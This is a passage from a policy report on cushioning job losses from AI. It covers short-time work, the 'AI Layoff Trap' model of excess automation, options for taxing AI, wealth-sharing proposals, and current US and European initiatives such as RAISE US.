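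Short-time work spreads a fall in work across the whole staff. Suppose an accounts department of ten people, each earning $60,000 a year, has a fifth less work to do. Instead of dismissing two people, the employer puts all ten on a four-day week, and the government pays half of the lost wages. Each person loses $6,000 a year, and the government pays $60,000 a year in total. Dismissing two people would cost them about $168,000 in total over 20 years, even in a strong economy.

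Short-time work compares favourably if the department's workload recovers within a year or so. If AI has permanently replaced a fifth of the work, the government has to keep paying or the layoffs happen later. Anthropic, citing research on short-time work in recessions, says such subsidies can preserve employment during a shock but can also prop up unproductive firms. The subsidies could also give a firm time to shrink as people retire or leave, without dismissing anyone, but beginners would find fewer openings.

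Bargaining over AI does best at giving workers a say. In the 1960s, some unions and employers set up automation funds, in which managers, workers' representatives and outside experts jointly decided how to help people whose jobs were ending. After early failures, the fund at the meat packer Armour began combining relocation, retraining and government aid. Equitable Growth judges that such funds reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. They cost the government little because employers paid for them.

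Few exposed workers could bargain in this way now. Just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings found that the most exposed occupations tend to be the least unionised. A government that wanted workers to have a say would need to change labour law or create other bodies to represent them.

### The AI Layoff Trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) describe a model in which competing firms automate more than is good even for their own profits. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves money, but the worker then has less to spend, so every firm in the market loses some sales. If ten similar firms compete, the one that dismissed the worker keeps the whole saving but bears only a tenth of the lost sales. Each firm has this incentive whatever the others do, so they all keep automating even if they foresee the problem. A monopolist would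 bear the whole loss, so it would not automate too much.

The share of tasks that each firm automates is

A_firm = (s − ℓ/N) / k

The share that would maximise the firms' combined profits is

A_joint = (s − ℓ) / k

The sales lost for each automated task are

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

- s is what a firm saves on each automated task, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- N is the number of firms.
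- k is how quickly automation gets more expensive as a firm moves on to harder tasks.
- λ is the share of their income that workers spend in this market.
- η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs or public help.
- w is the wage for the task.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, workers spend half their income in the market, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost wages. Each automated task then saves a firm $70 and removes $35 of spending from the market (0.5 × 0.7 × $100). With ten firms, each firm takes only $3.50 of that loss into account. The table sets k at $100 and varies the share of wages recovered.

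| Lost wages recovered (%) | Tasks firms automate (%) | Tasks that would maximise combined profits (%) | Excess automation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 20.0 | 45.0 |
| 30 | 66.5 | 35.0 | 31.5 |
| 75 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 120 | 71.0 | 80.0 | −9.0 |

Wage insurance, severance pay and successful retraining help displaced workers recover more of their income. In the model, this hardly changes how much firms automate, but less of that automation does damage. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little, because each firm would receive only a tenth of the extra sales.

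In the model, a basic income doesn't reduce excess automation, because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. A tax on profits doesn't either, because the automation plan that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it. Giving workers a share of profits reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it. Voluntary agreements between firms fail because each firm gains by breaking them. Only a tax on each automated task eliminates the excess. In the example with 30 percent recovery, the right tax is $31.50 per task, the part of the $35 loss that falls on other firms.

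Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that falling wages, new competitors and spending by the firms' owners did not eliminate the problem under the conditions they consider plausible. Better AI made it worse, because each firm automated more to take customers from its rivals, and the gains cancelled out when every firm did the same.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the 30 percent figure, which is an illustration, not an estimate. Past layoffs suggest a higher figure. In the fifth year after losing their jobs, displaced workers in Pennsylvania earned about 75 percent of what they otherwise would have, and those in Washington State earned 84 percent. At 75 percent, the excess is about a third of what it is at 30 percent. The 30 percent figure could still apply if AI closed off many occupations at once.

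The model also covers a single market in one period, with identical firms and no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls. Money that leaves one market is usually income for firms in another, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that layoffs in several sectors would reinforce one another. They count losses in money, but prices fall when spending does, so people who keep their jobs can buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this measure understates the benefits when AI also raises output.

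Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing the model by looking for mass layoffs and falling profits in the same industries. They accept that displacement has not reached the scale needed to show this, and present the problem as a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. Other forecasts omit this problem. Anthropic's tool for exploring AI's economic effects calculates output without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

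### Taxing AI and sharing the gains

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI. A tax can discourage harmful activity, move money from those who gain to those who lose, and pay for regulators. A tax is easier to pass than most regulation because the US Senate can approve tax bills by a simple majority, but choosing what to tax is harder.

| What the government taxes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
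|---|---|---|
| Each automated task | It targets the cause of displacement directly. | Officials can't easily see which tasks a firm has automated, or which people it never hired. |
| Data centres' electricity | Utilities already measure it. | It also falls on AI that replaces nobody, and companies can move elsewhere. |
| AI use, measured in tokens or computing power | It grows with the use of AI. | It taxes tools that help workers as much as tools that replace them. |
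| Profits or capital gains | The tax system already collects it. | It raises money but does little to change decisions about automation. |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The weaknesses in the table suggest using AI taxes mainly to pay for other policies, at least until officials can measure automation. According to research that Faivre and Cen cite, South Korea's "robot tax", a change to its tax credit for investment in automation, may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that a country acting alone could push automation abroad.

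Some proposals would give everyone a share of AI's profits. Anthropic would like the government to extend the investment accounts it already opens for newborns to working-age adults, starting with the most exposed, and to fund them partly with shares in AI companies. Anthropic admits that the accounts would not cushion near-term losses. A $1,000 deposit growing at 5 percent a year is worth about $1,600 after ten years. The accounts might still affect legitimacy by giving people a reason to want AI companies to do well, though no study has tested this.

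Cash payments to everyone would reach every displaced worker but replace little of each one's loss. Paying roughly 270 million American adults $1,000 each would cost $270 billion a year, and would cover about a tenth of the $9,600 that the displaced worker on $60,000 loses in the fifth year. Compensating 1.1 million such workers for their entire loss after a layoff in good times would cost about $92 billion. A basic income makes more sense if AI leaves a large part of the population without work, because there would then be few wages to insure.

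The table rates each option on the five tests. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence for each policy.

| Option | Reach | Speed | Income | Jobs | Say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector training | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Wage insurance for all ages | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Stronger unemployment insurance | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
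| Notice and redeployment | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Short-time work | Weak | Strong | Strong while it lasts | Partial | Partial |
| Apprenticeships and hiring support | Beginners only | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Bargaining over AI | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Taxes on AI | Depends on how the money is spent | Weak | Depends on how the money is spent | Partial | Weak |
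| Shares or cash for everyone | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |

### Help for AI's losers or for all displaced workers

GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" programme for people displaced by AI, which could grow with the number affected. Roodman and Massenkoff also think a version of TAA is worth considering for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI, because it would give them time to recover. These workers may lose more than other displaced workers if their whole occupation is shrinking. By creating a dedicated programme, the government would also acknowledge that AI caused the harm, and similar acknowledgement may have mattered to voters who received trade aid.

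Equitable Growth prefers to put most of the money into help for all displaced workers, as President Nixon proposed in 1973. It says it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker who loses a job to AI much more generously than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. It also objects that eligibility checks for AI-specific aid would delay or exclude many people, as they did under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

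Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder than proving that trade did, because officials can count imports but can't easily see why a firm needs fewer analysts. If aid depended on the employer's explanation, companies could attribute ordinary layoffs to AI to help their staff, or deny AI's role to avoid bad publicity.

The evidence favours helping all displaced workers, with a supplement for people whose occupations are shrinking. Equitable Growth suggests making workers in high-risk occupations eligible automatically when they lose a job, so that nobody has to prove what caused the layoff. Governments would still have to decide which occupations to include, but they would make one decision for a whole group instead of one for every layoff.

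### Compensating people or slowing AI

The case for slowing automation is that compensation has never come close to making up for what displaced workers lose. Voters also seem to prefer protection to compensation, judging by their reaction to the 2018 and 2019 tariffs. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* adds a moral argument that people should do some jobs, such as care work, even if machines could do them.

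The argument against slowing AI adoption is that delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a new treatment. In Levy Yeyati's model, fast adoption is worth its extra costs if AI raises productivity enough, and current estimates suggest that it might. The Leadership Now Project's *Business Plan for America* argues that the best response to job losses from AI is to use AI to create new jobs, and proposes making it easier for firms to do so. Rules against dismissals would also do nothing for people seeking their first job.

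Many proposals fall between these positions and try to steer firms towards AI that helps workers. Equitable Growth proposes removing tax incentives to replace people with machines, and Anthropic proposes rewarding companies that keep and redeploy staff. Such measures protect workers less than a ban would, but they do not require officials to decide which uses of AI to allow.

Anthropic also accepts that rules on the pace of displacement could become necessary. It would support them if unemployment reached about 10 percent, provided they applied to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. The Layoff Trap model depends on the same logic. US unemployment has reached 10 percent only three times since the Second World War, so a great deal of displacement could happen before this condition was met. Anthropic, which sells AI, benefits from a high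 threshold.

A trigger based on unemployment could also take effect too late. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Many of those jobs would be gone before the unemployment rate peaked. The rate also misses displaced workers who have taken worse jobs and young people who have gone back to university. Anthropic recommends watching wages and the number of people in work as well.

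### If displacement stays modest

Ordinary unemployment insurance might be enough if AI creates about as many jobs as it eliminates. Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* lists Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, the consultancy McKinsey and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt among those who expect AI to add jobs overall, as earlier technologies did. The mass layoffs that Congress prepared for in 1962 did not come, which gives their view some support.

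But the number of jobs can grow while the people who lost the old ones do badly, as happened to displaced workers in occupations whose software requirements changed quickly. Ordinary insurance now leaves most of their losses uncovered. Modest displacement is therefore a good argument against a basic income or a large new AI agency, but a weaker one against faster payments and wage insurance, which would help people displaced for any reason. Lipson likewise calls apprenticeships "reforms worth making anyway". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* also argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify inaction.

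### What the public wants and what has happened

Retraining is among the most popular responses to AI job losses with the public, economists and AI experts, according to Work Shift. It also came first in Magistro and colleagues' survey, though not among Republicans. People may like retraining because it sounds constructive and requires little of anyone except the worker. Its popularity makes it easy to fund, but governments that rely on it risk breaking their promise to workers, as happened with TAA.

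National governments have done little so far. By June 2026, Congress had not dealt with the disruption AI could cause at work, and the White House had played down the risk of widespread job losses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US states have moved faster, mostly on data centres.

| Who | Measure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | A tax on the electricity data centres use | Approved by lawmakers |
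| Connecticut | Protections for workers in the CART Act | Law |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | A one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund | Bill in Congress |
| Senator Mark Kelly | A fund paid for by technology firms to support workers and infrastructure | Proposal |
| Trump administration | A merger of federal training programmes into one fund, with more apprenticeships | Proposal |
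| OpenAI | A fund that would give the public a share of AI's gains | Proposal |

*How Europe Can Survive the AI Labor Transition* (Coakley, 2026) calls for a dedicated line in the EU's 2028–2034 budget to help workers adjust. Coakley wants public trust to be an explicit aim, because people judge a transition partly by whether a few people gain while many lose.

Anthropic has published the most detailed framework of any AI company. It proposes starting the investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants and credits for keeping staff when unemployment is near 5 percent, and adding longer unemployment benefits and payments for basic needs at around 10 percent. If unemployment rose above any past peak, Anthropic would consider a basic income, a public wealth fund and new taxes, but it does not yet advocate any of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for a basic income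 by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). The company has also committed $200 million to research on policies it considers promising.

The largest joint effort is RAISE US, a non-profit that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, launched in June 2026. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) quotes Raimondo as saying that AI could bring "a certain level of unemployment that could destabilize our country and our democracy". The group works with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and plans to test wage insurance, short-time work and ways to move staff into new roles, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

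The group's funders include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so companies that sell AI are helping to pay for the response to it. The group says its policy research will take no corporate money. It has raised over $500 million and hopes to reach $1 billion. If it spent $500 million on courses at $13,000 each, it could train about 38,000 people, or roughly one in 30 of the long-tenured workers displaced in a typical year. Its effect will therefore depend on whether states and Congress pay to expand the pilots that work.
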